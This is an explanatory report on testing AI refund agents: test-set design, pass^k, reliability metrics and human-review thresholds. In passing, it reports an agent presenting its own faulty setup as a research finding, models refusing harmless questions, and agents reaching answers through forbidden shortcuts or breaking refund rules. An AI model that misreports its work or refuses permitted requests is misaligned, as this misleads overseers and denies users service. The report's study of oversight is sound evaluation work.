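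AutomationBench takes a similar approach to work that crosses several programs. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, agents use 47 tools for sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and HR, and software scores the final state without an LLM judge. Zapier sells automation software and based the tasks on patterns in its customers' work, so they are realistic for its own market and perhaps less so elsewhere. In one of the listed entries, Claude Opus 5 completes some of the steps for Claude Fable 5.1, so a company that deployed Fable 5.1 alone could not expect the same result.

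Tests also need realistic records. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) simulates a single company whose data include conflicting timestamps, incomplete records and search results that stop after one page without warning. Its developers report that models with good scores on tidier tests often make harmful mistakes there, such as issuing incorrect refunds or exposing customers' personal data.

GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is one of the newest tests of professional work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks from 14 specialist partners in 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in the paper's November comparison, although Kan and colleagues rate it poorly on software engineering. They chose fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, which don't include customer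 service, so a retailer learns little from the ranking.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, in five areas ranging from graphic design to planning experiments. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task without help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

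That 65% is the share of requirements that the work met, but Hong and colleagues write that every output would have needed revision or rejection if an employee at Epoch AI had submitted it. In one case, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment returned no answer, then presented this as a finding about the models it was studying.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, and again none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. The two models named in the title lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. Models have still improved. Epoch AI had to drop a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Eleven tasks at one research organisation, graded by its own staff, are a narrow sample, but the grading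 standard is closer to a real employer's than that of most benchmarks.

Public benchmarks remain useful for shortlisting models. A model that scores 50% on τ-bench's retail tasks, when scored correctly, is a poor candidate for the refund desk if others score over 80%. Benchmarks also show where a model is weak, give testers designs to copy, and track progress over time. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect better scores on three tests of professional work to accompany greater practical usefulness. But they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could take over a whole job. Public scores also can't show whether an agent will apply a particular retailer's rules to its orders.

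### Building the retailer's own test set

The retailer should begin with real customer cases. A random sample from several months of support logs is better than a list of cases that employees remember, because people remember the unusual ones. Testers replace names and addresses, then rebuild the database as it was when each customer wrote. They should keep some of the flaws in the records, such as a missing delivery date or two accounts for one person. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* similarly recommends starting with tasks that office staff do regularly and rechecking them as models improve.

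A random sample of 200 cases may contain no fraud attempt and no refund above $1,000, so the retailer has to add rare, costly cases deliberately. It can then no longer use the plain average as a forecast. Suppose costly cases are 3% of real requests but half of the test set, and the agent succeeds on 95% of ordinary cases and 60% of costly ones. The plain average is 77.5%, while the rate to expect in service is

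0.97 × 95% + 0.03 × 60% ≈ 94%.

The retailer should also report the two groups separately, because the 40% failure rate on the cases that could cost it most is hidden in the 94% figure.

Next, at least two experienced employees independently decide the right outcome of each test case. If they disagree about whether a customer deserves a refund, the company rule is probably unclear, and the case can't be graded until someone clarifies it. Where two outcomes are acceptable, the test should accept both. Someone should then complete each task with the agent's own tools, which reveals tasks that no agent could solve.

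Testers then divide the cases into two sets. Developers use one to improve the agent and never see the other, which the retailer saves for the decision on release. Without this separation, luck inflates the score of the version developers choose. If they try 20 equally good versions of the instructions, each with a true success rate of 80%, and test every version on a fresh set of 100 cases, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average. Reusing the same cases reduces this effect somewhat, but developers then start to write instructions for those particular customers, which also inflates the score. If results from the hidden set influence a change to the agent, the retailer needs new hidden cases.

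Microsoft advises using hundreds of cases for each scenario and produces them by filling templates with real business data. This is a cheap way to vary names, products and amounts. But 20 versions of one cancellation request do not give as much information as 20 different problems, since an agent that misunderstands the template will fail most of them. A standard approximation for the number of independent cases to which such a set is equivalent is

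n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where n is the number of cases, m is the number made from each template, and r is the correlation between results from the same template. With 200 cases, 20 from each of ten templates, and a correlation of 0.5, the set is worth only about 19 independent cases.

The final report should state the uncertainty beside every success rate. For n independent cases and a success rate p, an approximate 95% interval is

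p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

If an agent solves 92 of 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 87% to 97%. With 400 cases and the same success rate, the interval narrows to about 89% to 95%.

The target for forbidden actions is zero, but this formula doesn't work when a test finds none, because it gives an interval of zero width. If none occur in n independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. After 300 cases without a forbidden action, the agent might still take one in 1% of runs, or five times a day at a shop that handles 500 refunds a day.

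## Measuring consistency, robustness and confidence

One run of each test case shows how often the refund agent succeeds. Testers have to repeat the cases to learn whether it would succeed on them again. They can also reword the customer's request, make the tools fail, and ask the agent how sure it is of its work.

### Repeating the same task

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Researchers often use pass@k for models that write code, where a programmer can generate ten versions and keep one that passes the tests. A retailer can't pay ten refunds and keep the right one. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench, for work in which every attempt counts.

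Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks eight times.

| | Agent A always solves the same 80 tasks | Agent B has an 80% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 0.8⁸ ≈ 16.8% |
| pass@8 | 80% | 1 − 0.2⁸ > 99.99% |

A test with one run per task would give both agents a score of about 80%. Most customers write only once, so both agents would fail about 20 customers in 100. But agent A's failures may share a cause, such as orders paid with two cards, in which case the retailer can send those orders to employees. Agent B could fail on any case. If two customers bring it the same case, they get different results 32% of the time, which is hard to explain to the customer whose case failed. However, after a failure, a second attempt often succeeds with agent B and never with agent A, so agent B is the better choice for work that software can check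 before anything irreversible happens.

Testers don't know a task's true success rate, so they estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeed,

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With five successes in six runs, 5 of the 15 possible groups of four avoid the failed run, so pass^4 is 33%. Testers then average the results over all tasks.

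Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. If a task's true success rate is 50%, its pass^2 is 25%. Two test runs produce two successes a quarter of the time and one success half the time. Squaring the observed rates therefore gives an average of 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 37.5%, while the formula above averages 25%.

Repeated runs are a poor substitute for new cases. The formula for cases made from templates also applies to them, with the runs of one case treated like the cases from one template. For 100 cases run five times each, agent B's results are equivalent to 500 independent results, while agent A's are equivalent to only 100 because its repeats give the same result as the first run.

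### Errors over many steps

If a run has fifty steps that each succeed 98% of the time, and errors are independent, the whole run has only a 36% chance of success. Without independence, the same 98% is compatible with a success rate for whole runs anywhere from 0% to 98%. The rate is 98% if all the errors fall in the same 2% of runs, and 0% if every run contains exactly one error, with the errors spread evenly across the steps.

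In practice, errors tend to cluster, because a confusing order causes errors at several steps. For the same average error rate per step, clustering leaves more runs free of errors than multiplying the per-step success rates predicts. Runs also succeed more often if the agent corrects its errors. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten, the rate of lasting errors falls from 2% to 0.2% per step, and a fifty-step run succeeds about 90% of the time.

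Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the exact overall success rate when each rate is measured only on runs in which every earlier step succeeded. The 59% success rate of VIVID, the tourism company's agent, is the product of such rates.

The same mistake can make a second check look better than it is. Suppose the agent gets 5% of refunds wrong, and a checker misses 10% of the errors testers plant. Multiplying the two suggests that 0.5% of refunds will still be wrong after the check. But if the checker is another copy of the same model, it may miss 60% of the errors the agent actually makes, which would leave 3% of refunds wrong. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warn against multiplying the reliabilities of such components.

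### The main formulas

The most thorough attempt to measure all this comes from Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. They divide reliability into four dimensions:

- consistency, or whether the agent behaves the same way under the same conditions
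- robustness, or whether it copes when conditions change
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often and how badly it breaks rules.

The four dimensions contain twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the most important ones for a retailer.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
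| Robustness | Success rate under changed conditions ÷ normal success rate, with a maximum of 1 |
| Calibration | 1 − the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, over groups of cases with similar confidence |
| Discrimination | Share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence (a tie counts as half) |
| Brier score | 1 − the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
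| Safety | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the worst violation in those tasks) |

With five runs per task, a task's outcome consistency is 1 if all runs have the same outcome, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two do. An agent that always fails scores 1, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't depend on capability. Reports should therefore always give the success rate alongside the score.

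Using so few runs also inflates the scores of inconsistent agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run should score 0, but over five runs it will average 0.20, because all five results sometimes match by chance. Agent B should score 0.36 but will average 0.49.

Two further measures compare the actions in successful runs. The first compares how often the agent took each kind of action, and the second compares the sequence of actions. If the refund agent looks up the order before the company rules in one run and after them in the next, the first measure is 1 but the second is 0.5, because turning one list of four calls into the other takes two substitutions. A retailer needn't mind this difference, but it would mind if the agent swapped the sequence of cancelling and refunding.

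### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that an earlier review had found free of errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. GPT-4o rewrote each request five ways to imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In other runs, the researchers changed the format of dates, times and field names in the tools, or injected faults into 20% of tool calls.

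Exact figures for the airline tasks appear in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. The pass^2 row is calculated from the first two rows.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| pass^2 | 13% | 54% | 74% |
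| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The paper's main conclusion is that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which capability improved rapidly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

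The size of this contrast depends partly on the scales used. Claude 3 Haiku failed four runs out of five and still scored 0.76 for consistency, because it usually failed the same tasks every time. This may also partly explain why small models often appeared as consistent as large ones, though Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. GPT-5.5 scored about 20 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2 on pass^2, which gives no credit for consistent failure, and its success rate was higher by the same amount. The overall reliability score, an average of the first three dimensions, rose from 0.81 to 0.89, closing 42% of the gap to a perfect score. The increase in the success rate closed 48% of the gap to 100%.

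There are also too few airline results to establish small differences between models. If a model succeeded at one of the 26 tasks in all five attempts instead of three, its outcome consistency would rise by 0.037, more than the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

On the tracker, outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 across both benchmarks. An agent would score 0.87 if a single run differed from the rest on one task in five. *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, gives a lower range of 30% to 75%, but the formula used then wrongly gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. Princeton has since corrected it.

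Model settings may also have affected the comparison. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but six of the 15 models were reasoning models, which don't offer this setting and ran with their vendors' defaults. Any extra randomness would lower their consistency scores relative to the others.

### Tool faults and rewording

Agents seemed to handle tool faults very well. On the tracker, 12 of the 15 kept at least 95% of their normal success rate. The test was gentler than the 20% fault rate suggests, however. After each fault, software retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. By the published procedure, the share of calls that still returned a fault was

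0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%.

An agent that makes ten calls would therefore meet a fault in about one run out of five. Nine in ten of these faults were obvious failures, such as timeouts or rejected requests, and one in ten was an incomplete, malformed or empty response that an agent might mistake for a real answer. The procedure never simulates a function that runs but whose reply is lost, so a retailer has to add a test for this fault, which can lead an agent to refund an $89 coffee machine twice and pay the customer $178.

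Agents lost more successes when customers phrased the same request differently. Scores on the tracker ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the worst-affected agent lost almost a quarter of its successes. Rewording would lower GPT-5.2's success rate on the airline tasks from 60% to about 53%. Losses were larger on GAIA, probably because a small misreading there can lead an agent to run a different web search, while an airline's tools allow only a few sensible actions. Some of the loss may come from the test itself, since the paper describes filters for stray formatting and very short texts but no check that each new version kept the original meaning.

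GPT-5.5 did not follow the general pattern. On the airline tasks, rewording had no effect on its success rate, but changing formats reduced its successes by 8%. A retailer whose order system switches from "14:00" to "2:00 PM" after an update could see a similar drop.

Newer models broke the rules less often, but GPT-5.5 still did so in 6.4% of airline tasks. The most common violation across models was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify violations, and they acknowledge that LLM judges have reliability problems of their own.

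### Whether an agent knows when it is wrong

After each task, the researchers showed the agent its own trajectory and asked it for a confidence score from 0 to 100. They could instead have trained a separate model to predict failures or examined token probabilities, but few businesses that rent a model can do either.

Calibration and discrimination measure different things, as three imaginary agents show. Each of them gets 80 of 100 refunds right.

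| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every case | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 90% on 80 cases (72 right) and 40% on the other 20 (8 right) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 99% and 89% on the same two groups | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which refunds are wrong. Random numbers would get a discrimination score of 0.5, as Princeton's *Methodology* explains. The third agent is badly overconfident, yet an employee who checked its 20 least confident cases would find 12 of the 20 errors, the same number as with the second agent. The order of the confidence scores therefore matters more than their level for choosing which cases a person should review.

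Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models. On the airline tasks, however, much of the improvement may come from higher accuracy. The paper's plots show that all agents were overconfident on these tasks. If an agent is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its success rate plus its calibration error. That gives 88% for Claude 3 Haiku, 88% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for GPT-5.5. Average confidence was therefore similar across the three models, and the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed because success rates rose.

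Discrimination improved on the airline tasks, from worse than chance for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.72 for GPT-5.5. But according to the paper, discarding the least confident airline answers raised accuracy no more than discarding answers at random for most models. On GAIA, discrimination stagnated, and some of the newest models did worse. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeded 80.0% of the time but had a discrimination score of only 0.54. A business that used that agent's confidence to decide which cases to check would catch hardly more errors than if it chose cases at random.

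### Easy tasks, many times over

The newest model in the Princeton study came out in May 2026, so the best evidence on consistency for the models of late 2026 comes from a simpler kind of test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill but change names, order or visual details, and sometimes the answer.

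Each model answered every question six times, without tools. The strictest score, family pass^4, is the chance that four runs on each of the four questions, 16 in all, are correct. For one family it is

C(c₁, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(c₂, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(c₃, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(c₄, 4)/C(6, 4),

where c₁ to c₄ are the numbers of correct answers to the four questions. A single wrong answer in a family's 24 runs cuts its score from 100% to 33%.

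The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4 score, 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by less than 7 percentage points on single tries and by 29 on family pass^4. Refusals to answer harmless questions accounted for more than 4 of those points.

On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and about half from questions it got right in only some runs. Requiring correct answers to four different questions magnifies both kinds of failure. When Kelly and colleagues instead required four correct answers to the same question, the top five models averaged 95.5%.

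In these results, multiplying success rates worked across the different questions in a family but not across repeated answers to the same question. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right in only 70% of families, but it did so in 92.4% because its errors mostly recurred on the same question. Errors on the four different questions in a family were almost independent. The chance of answering one question correctly all four times was 97.5%, and raising that to the fourth power gives about 90%, close to the actual score. Repeating a customer's original message therefore misses most of the failures that similar messages would reveal, so the retailer should test several versions of each case as well as several runs.

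Different models often failed on the same question. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong at least once, while models had little trouble with the other three. Using another vendor's model to check an agent's work may therefore help less than the retailer expects.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Giving Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason raised its family pass^4 from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. A retailer that asks for a photo of a damaged coffee machine should test the agent's reading of the photo separately from the rest of the refund process.

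The failure rates don't apply to ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in their trial panel had got wrong. They also don't show that people are more consistent than models. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but each of them tried a question only once.

### Whether more capability would be enough

Separate measures of reliability are useful as long as agents make mistakes, because two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do. If models keep improving, these measures might become unnecessary, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and 100% confidence in its answers is always justified. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but note that it holds only at perfect accuracy. Current agents are well short of that on realistic tasks, and researchers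 keep making the tests harder.

The objection is partly right about consistency. An agent with an average success rate of 80% can have a pass^8 anywhere from 17% to 80%. At 99%, pass^8 must be between 92% and 99%, so measuring it adds much less information. The refund agent has a narrow job and could reach that level, even if general-purpose agents do not.

The reply is much stronger for robustness, because an agent's 99% score on neatly worded requests with working tools does not limit how far its accuracy could fall when customers make typos or the order system changes its date format. Confidence scores also remain useful as long as the agent makes errors. At 500 refunds a day, 99% accuracy still leaves five wrong refunds a day for the retailer to find.

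The Princeton study covers two benchmarks with one harness each, and another harness could change the scores. The study also acknowledges that other measures were possible. These limits don't favour either side. The approach is easier to trust than any particular score, and a retailer can apply it cheaply to its own cases. It could run each of 200 cases five times as written, once in each of five rewordings and once with lost replies from the payment system. At 25 cents a run, the model would cost $550 for all 2,200 runs.

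## Deciding how much work humans must review

Once the retailer has measured its agent's success rate, it has to decide how to handle the failures. For each finished case, it can accept the agent's result or send the case to an employee. The rule for choosing between them is called the oversight policy. Under a simple policy, the agent reports how confident it is, and every case below a threshold goes to an employee. Customers then experience the combined success rate of the agent and the employees.

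### Reliability and cost of the combined system

Let c be the share of cases the business accepts without review, a the share of those that are right, and h the share of reviewed cases that are right after the review. A case can end well in either group, so the reliability of the combined system is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

Suppose the agent gets 475 of 500 refunds right (95%). The retailer accepts the 400 with the highest confidence, of which 396 are right, and employees review the other 100, of which the agent got 79 right. If 95 of those are right after review, then

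R = 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 98.2%,

and the number of wrong refunds falls from 25 to nine. If the retailer had picked the 100 cases at random, the agent would already have been right on about 95 of them, and reviewers with a 95% success rate would have added nothing. Sending all 500 to the same reviewers would also give 95%, unless they did better on the easy cases. Review therefore helps only where people do better than the agent, and the confidence score has to find those cases.

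The cost per case is

C = k + (1 − c) × r,

where k is the cost of running the agent and r the cost of one review. At 25 cents a run and $1 a review, the policy above costs 45 cents per refund. If every review costs the same, the cheapest policy that reaches a given reliability is the one with the least review.

Instead of setting a target, a business can also compare the time or money spent on checking with the losses from errors. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a full check of a financial brief takes 27 minutes, and an error that gets through wastes ten hours. If a full check finds every error, checking all the briefs saves time when more than 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5% of them contain an error. If a $1 check catches only half of the wrong refunds and each wrong refund costs the shop $89, checking a group of refunds saves money when more than about 2.2% of them are wrong. In the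 example, the error rate is far above that level for the 100 doubtful refunds and below it for the 400 accepted ones.

### How READY chooses and tests a threshold

The values of a and h are unknown before release, and a threshold that looks good on past cases may owe something to luck. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a procedure for dealing with this. They work at Scale AI, which published the method in September 2026 under the name READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. It goes like this:

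1. The business defines success for its own work and sets a target for R.
2. It runs the agent on a set of test cases and records each result and the agent's stated confidence.
3. It splits the cases at random. On the first half, it looks for the threshold that needs the least review while R stays at least five percentage points above the target.
4. It freezes that threshold.
5. It applies the threshold to the second half and calculates a lower bound for R. The policy qualifies only if this bound reaches the target.

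The lower bound is

L = c × a_low + (1 − c) × h,

where a_low is a one-sided 95% lower bound on the accuracy of the accepted cases. If the true accuracy were below a_low, a result as good as the one observed would occur at most 5% of the time. The formula makes no allowance for uncertainty about h, which is an assumption unless someone has measured it.

The five-point margin in step 3 compensates for luck in choosing the best threshold. Chatrath and colleagues tried 31 targets on 16 agents. With the margin, 95% of the chosen policies qualified on the second half, compared with 46% without it.

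The agent finishes its work before anyone decides whether to review it, so the business can try any number of review thresholds on the same saved runs. However, the second half of the runs is a hidden test set, so the business can test only one threshold on it.

### Sixteen agents on 750 clinical audits

Chatrath and colleagues applied the method to questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record, applies the medical standard and answers yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". The researchers split 750 cases into two equal halves. They counted an answer as a success if it matched the reference answer, and assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time.

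A risk-coverage curve shows how useful an agent's confidence is. Coverage is the share of cases accepted, starting with the most confident, and risk is the share of accepted cases that are wrong. Risk falls as the business accepts fewer cases if confidence is informative, and the curve is flat if it isn't. The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

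Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 start from almost the same point and then diverge. The case counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First half: errors when accepting every case | 27.5% | 27.2% |
| First half: errors when accepting the most confident 50% | 16.3% | 20.8% |
| First half: area under the risk-coverage curve | 0.203 | 0.222 |
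| Second half: cases sent to review | 111 (29.6%) | 147 (39.2%) |
| Second half: accepted cases that were right | 221 of 264 (83.7%) | 178 of 228 (78.1%) |
| Second half: combined reliability | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Second half: lower bound | 82.6% | 79.7% |

For Sonnet 5, the combined reliability is 0.704 × 83.7% + 0.296 × 90% = 85.6%. Both agents meet the 76% target, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more human work. The two would look the same in a ranking by accuracy alone.

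The two agents were equally accurate only on the first half. On the second half, adding up the published results for each type of answer gives an accuracy of 75% for Sonnet 5 and 69% for GPT-5.4, so Sonnet 5's higher reliability there came partly from better answers. The researchers picked these two agents specifically because the quality of their confidence scores differed. Across all 16 agents, however, accuracy was practically unrelated to discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones), so a business can't infer one from the other.

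Sonnet 5 could have managed with less review than 29.6%. For a 71% target, the procedure chose a threshold that sent only 12% of cases to reviewers, and its lower bound on the second half was 78.3%, enough for the 76% target as well. Nobody could have known that without looking at the test cases, so the safety margin required the extra review.

GLM-5.2 needed human review on the smallest share of cases, 10.9%, but still failed. Its combined reliability was 76.2%, 0.2 points above the target, but the lower bound was 72.5%. It had been right on 75.7% of the first half, as often as any agent in the study, but on only about 71% of the second. The policy would have failed even with better reviewers, because they would have seen only 41 of the 375 cases. If they had got every one right, the lower bound would have been 73.6%. More test cases would hardly have helped either, because it would take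 more than 70,000 to show that a 0.2-point difference was real. A stricter threshold would have worked, but humans would have had to review 32% of the cases.

Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only because people reviewed every case. It gave only five different confidence values in the whole study, which left few possible thresholds, and none reached the required 81% on the first half without sending every case to review. Its reliability of exactly 90% is therefore just the assumed success rate of the reviewers.

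Coarse confidence scores distort other comparisons too. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate on the first half, and Qwen's confidence scores predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. Yet Qwen needed human review for 61.9% of its work, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because Qwen's next available threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Comparing agents at several targets is safer than relying on one.

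An oversight policy can also select answers for review by type, not just by confidence. As a control, the researchers sent every "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous" answer to review and applied the threshold only to the rest. They expected this to waste reviewers' time, but it required slightly less review on average over all targets (48.9% compared with 53.0%) because those answers were wrong more often. A retailer could try similar rules, such as reviewing every order paid with two cards, and test them on its saved runs in the same way.

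### Whether the assumptions hold

Nobody reviewed the escalated cases in this study, so the 90% success rate for reviewers is a guess. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge this and report the lowest rate at which each policy would still qualify, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5's policy and 80.5% for GPT-5.4's. When they assumed 80% and chose new thresholds, Sonnet 5 needed human review for 41.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 needed it for 68.8%, while nine of the 16 agents had to send every case to people.

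*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the cases, provides some evidence on the reviewers. Three models set the reference answers by majority vote, and clinicians checked a sample. The clinicians matched the reference in 64 of 70 cases (91%), close to the 90% figure, but their rate was lower where the models had disagreed. They matched all 46 unanimous answers and only 18 of the 24 (75%) decided by a two-to-one vote. When two clinicians judged the same 25 cases, they agreed on 80% of them. If the cases an agent is unsure about resemble the ones that split the models, 75% is a better guess than 90%. At that rate, Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify but GPT-5.4's would not. The samples are small, and the clinicians read the models' reports instead of searching the records themselves.

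Two of the three models that wrote the reference answers, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the 16 agents tested, which may have inflated their scores.

There is stronger evidence that escalated cases are harder for people too. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave crowd workers and GPT-5-mini questions on general knowledge, long texts and spotting deception. The workers' majority answer was right on 49.9% of all questions, but on only 28.4% of those where the model was least confident. The model alone got 37.7% of those right, so sending them to unaided people would have made the results worse. Choosing between human and model by confidence raised overall accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The retailer should do better, because experienced refund staff know far more about refunds than crowd workers know about graduate-level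 science. But it can't assume that its reviewers' average success rate applies to the hardest fifth of its cases.

The test cases may not resemble future work either. CliniCARE-Bench deliberately includes many difficult records, and the paper warns that the mix does not reflect how often each answer occurs in practice. All the records come from one medical centre, and the 750 cases consist of 25 questions applied to 30 patients each. Both halves contain the same questions, so the results don't show how the policies would do on new ones. A threshold that a retailer chose in spring might let too much work through without review in December, when customers ask about gifts and late parcels.

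The amount of review required also depends on how success is defined. An audit can reach the right answer by a forbidden shortcut, such as relying on a billing code alone, just as a refund agent can pay the right amount without checking the rules. Counting such runs as failures raised the required review from 29.6% to 41.6% for Sonnet 5, from 39.2% to 46.9% for GPT-5.4, and from about 38% to 100% for two of the Gemini models.

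Finally, a target of 76% is low. A retailer with 500 refunds a day would meet it while getting 120 of them wrong. In the clinical study, every agent needed more than 90% review at a target of 85%, and no policy could exceed 90% accuracy, because neither the reviewers nor the accepted cases were more accurate than that. The same arithmetic applies to refunds, although they are easier than clinical audits. If the retailer wants 99% accuracy, accepts 80% of cases without review, and has reviewers who are right 95% of the time, every accepted refund must be correct. If the reviewers are right 97% of the time, 99.5% of accepted refunds must be correct, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 600 accepted test cases without an error.

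### How well people catch an agent's errors

Most studies of reviewers measure the share of errors they catch, which is not the same as h. If the agent was right on a share q of the reviewed cases, and reviewers correct a share d of its errors but spoil a share f of its correct results, then

h = q × (1 − f) + (1 − q) × d.

Sonnet 5 was right on about 55% of the cases its policy sent to review. For accuracy on those cases after review (h) to reach 90%, reviewers would have to correct about 78% of the wrong answers, even if they never changed a right answer to a wrong one.

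People often miss defects in an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the visible checks didn't detect. The instructions warned that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). Beginners fixed it in 17% of their tasks and advanced programmers in 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

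Experts can have the same difficulty. In *EduPanel* (2026), they judged a model's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Applying those rates to Sonnet 5's reviewed cases gives

h = 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.44 ≈ 69%,

barely enough for its policy and far too low for GPT-5.4's. Even this is generous, because the experts often noticed an error without changing their own rating. Larger errors were easier to spot, so employees should find it easier to catch an $890 refund for an $89 coffee machine than a misapplied fee.

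Human reviewers were missing errors before AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites two trials of scientific peer review. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors in a paper. In the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine errors.

One difficulty with AI is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output because the system produced it. Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers with explanations. Accuracy on the low-confidence questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but mostly because people adopted correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, the improvement was not statistically significant.

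A clearer display of an agent's work may not help people catch more of its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people who checked the work of an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of 12 supervised attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 participants found errors faster with it, but not noticeably more often, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Many justified a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable.

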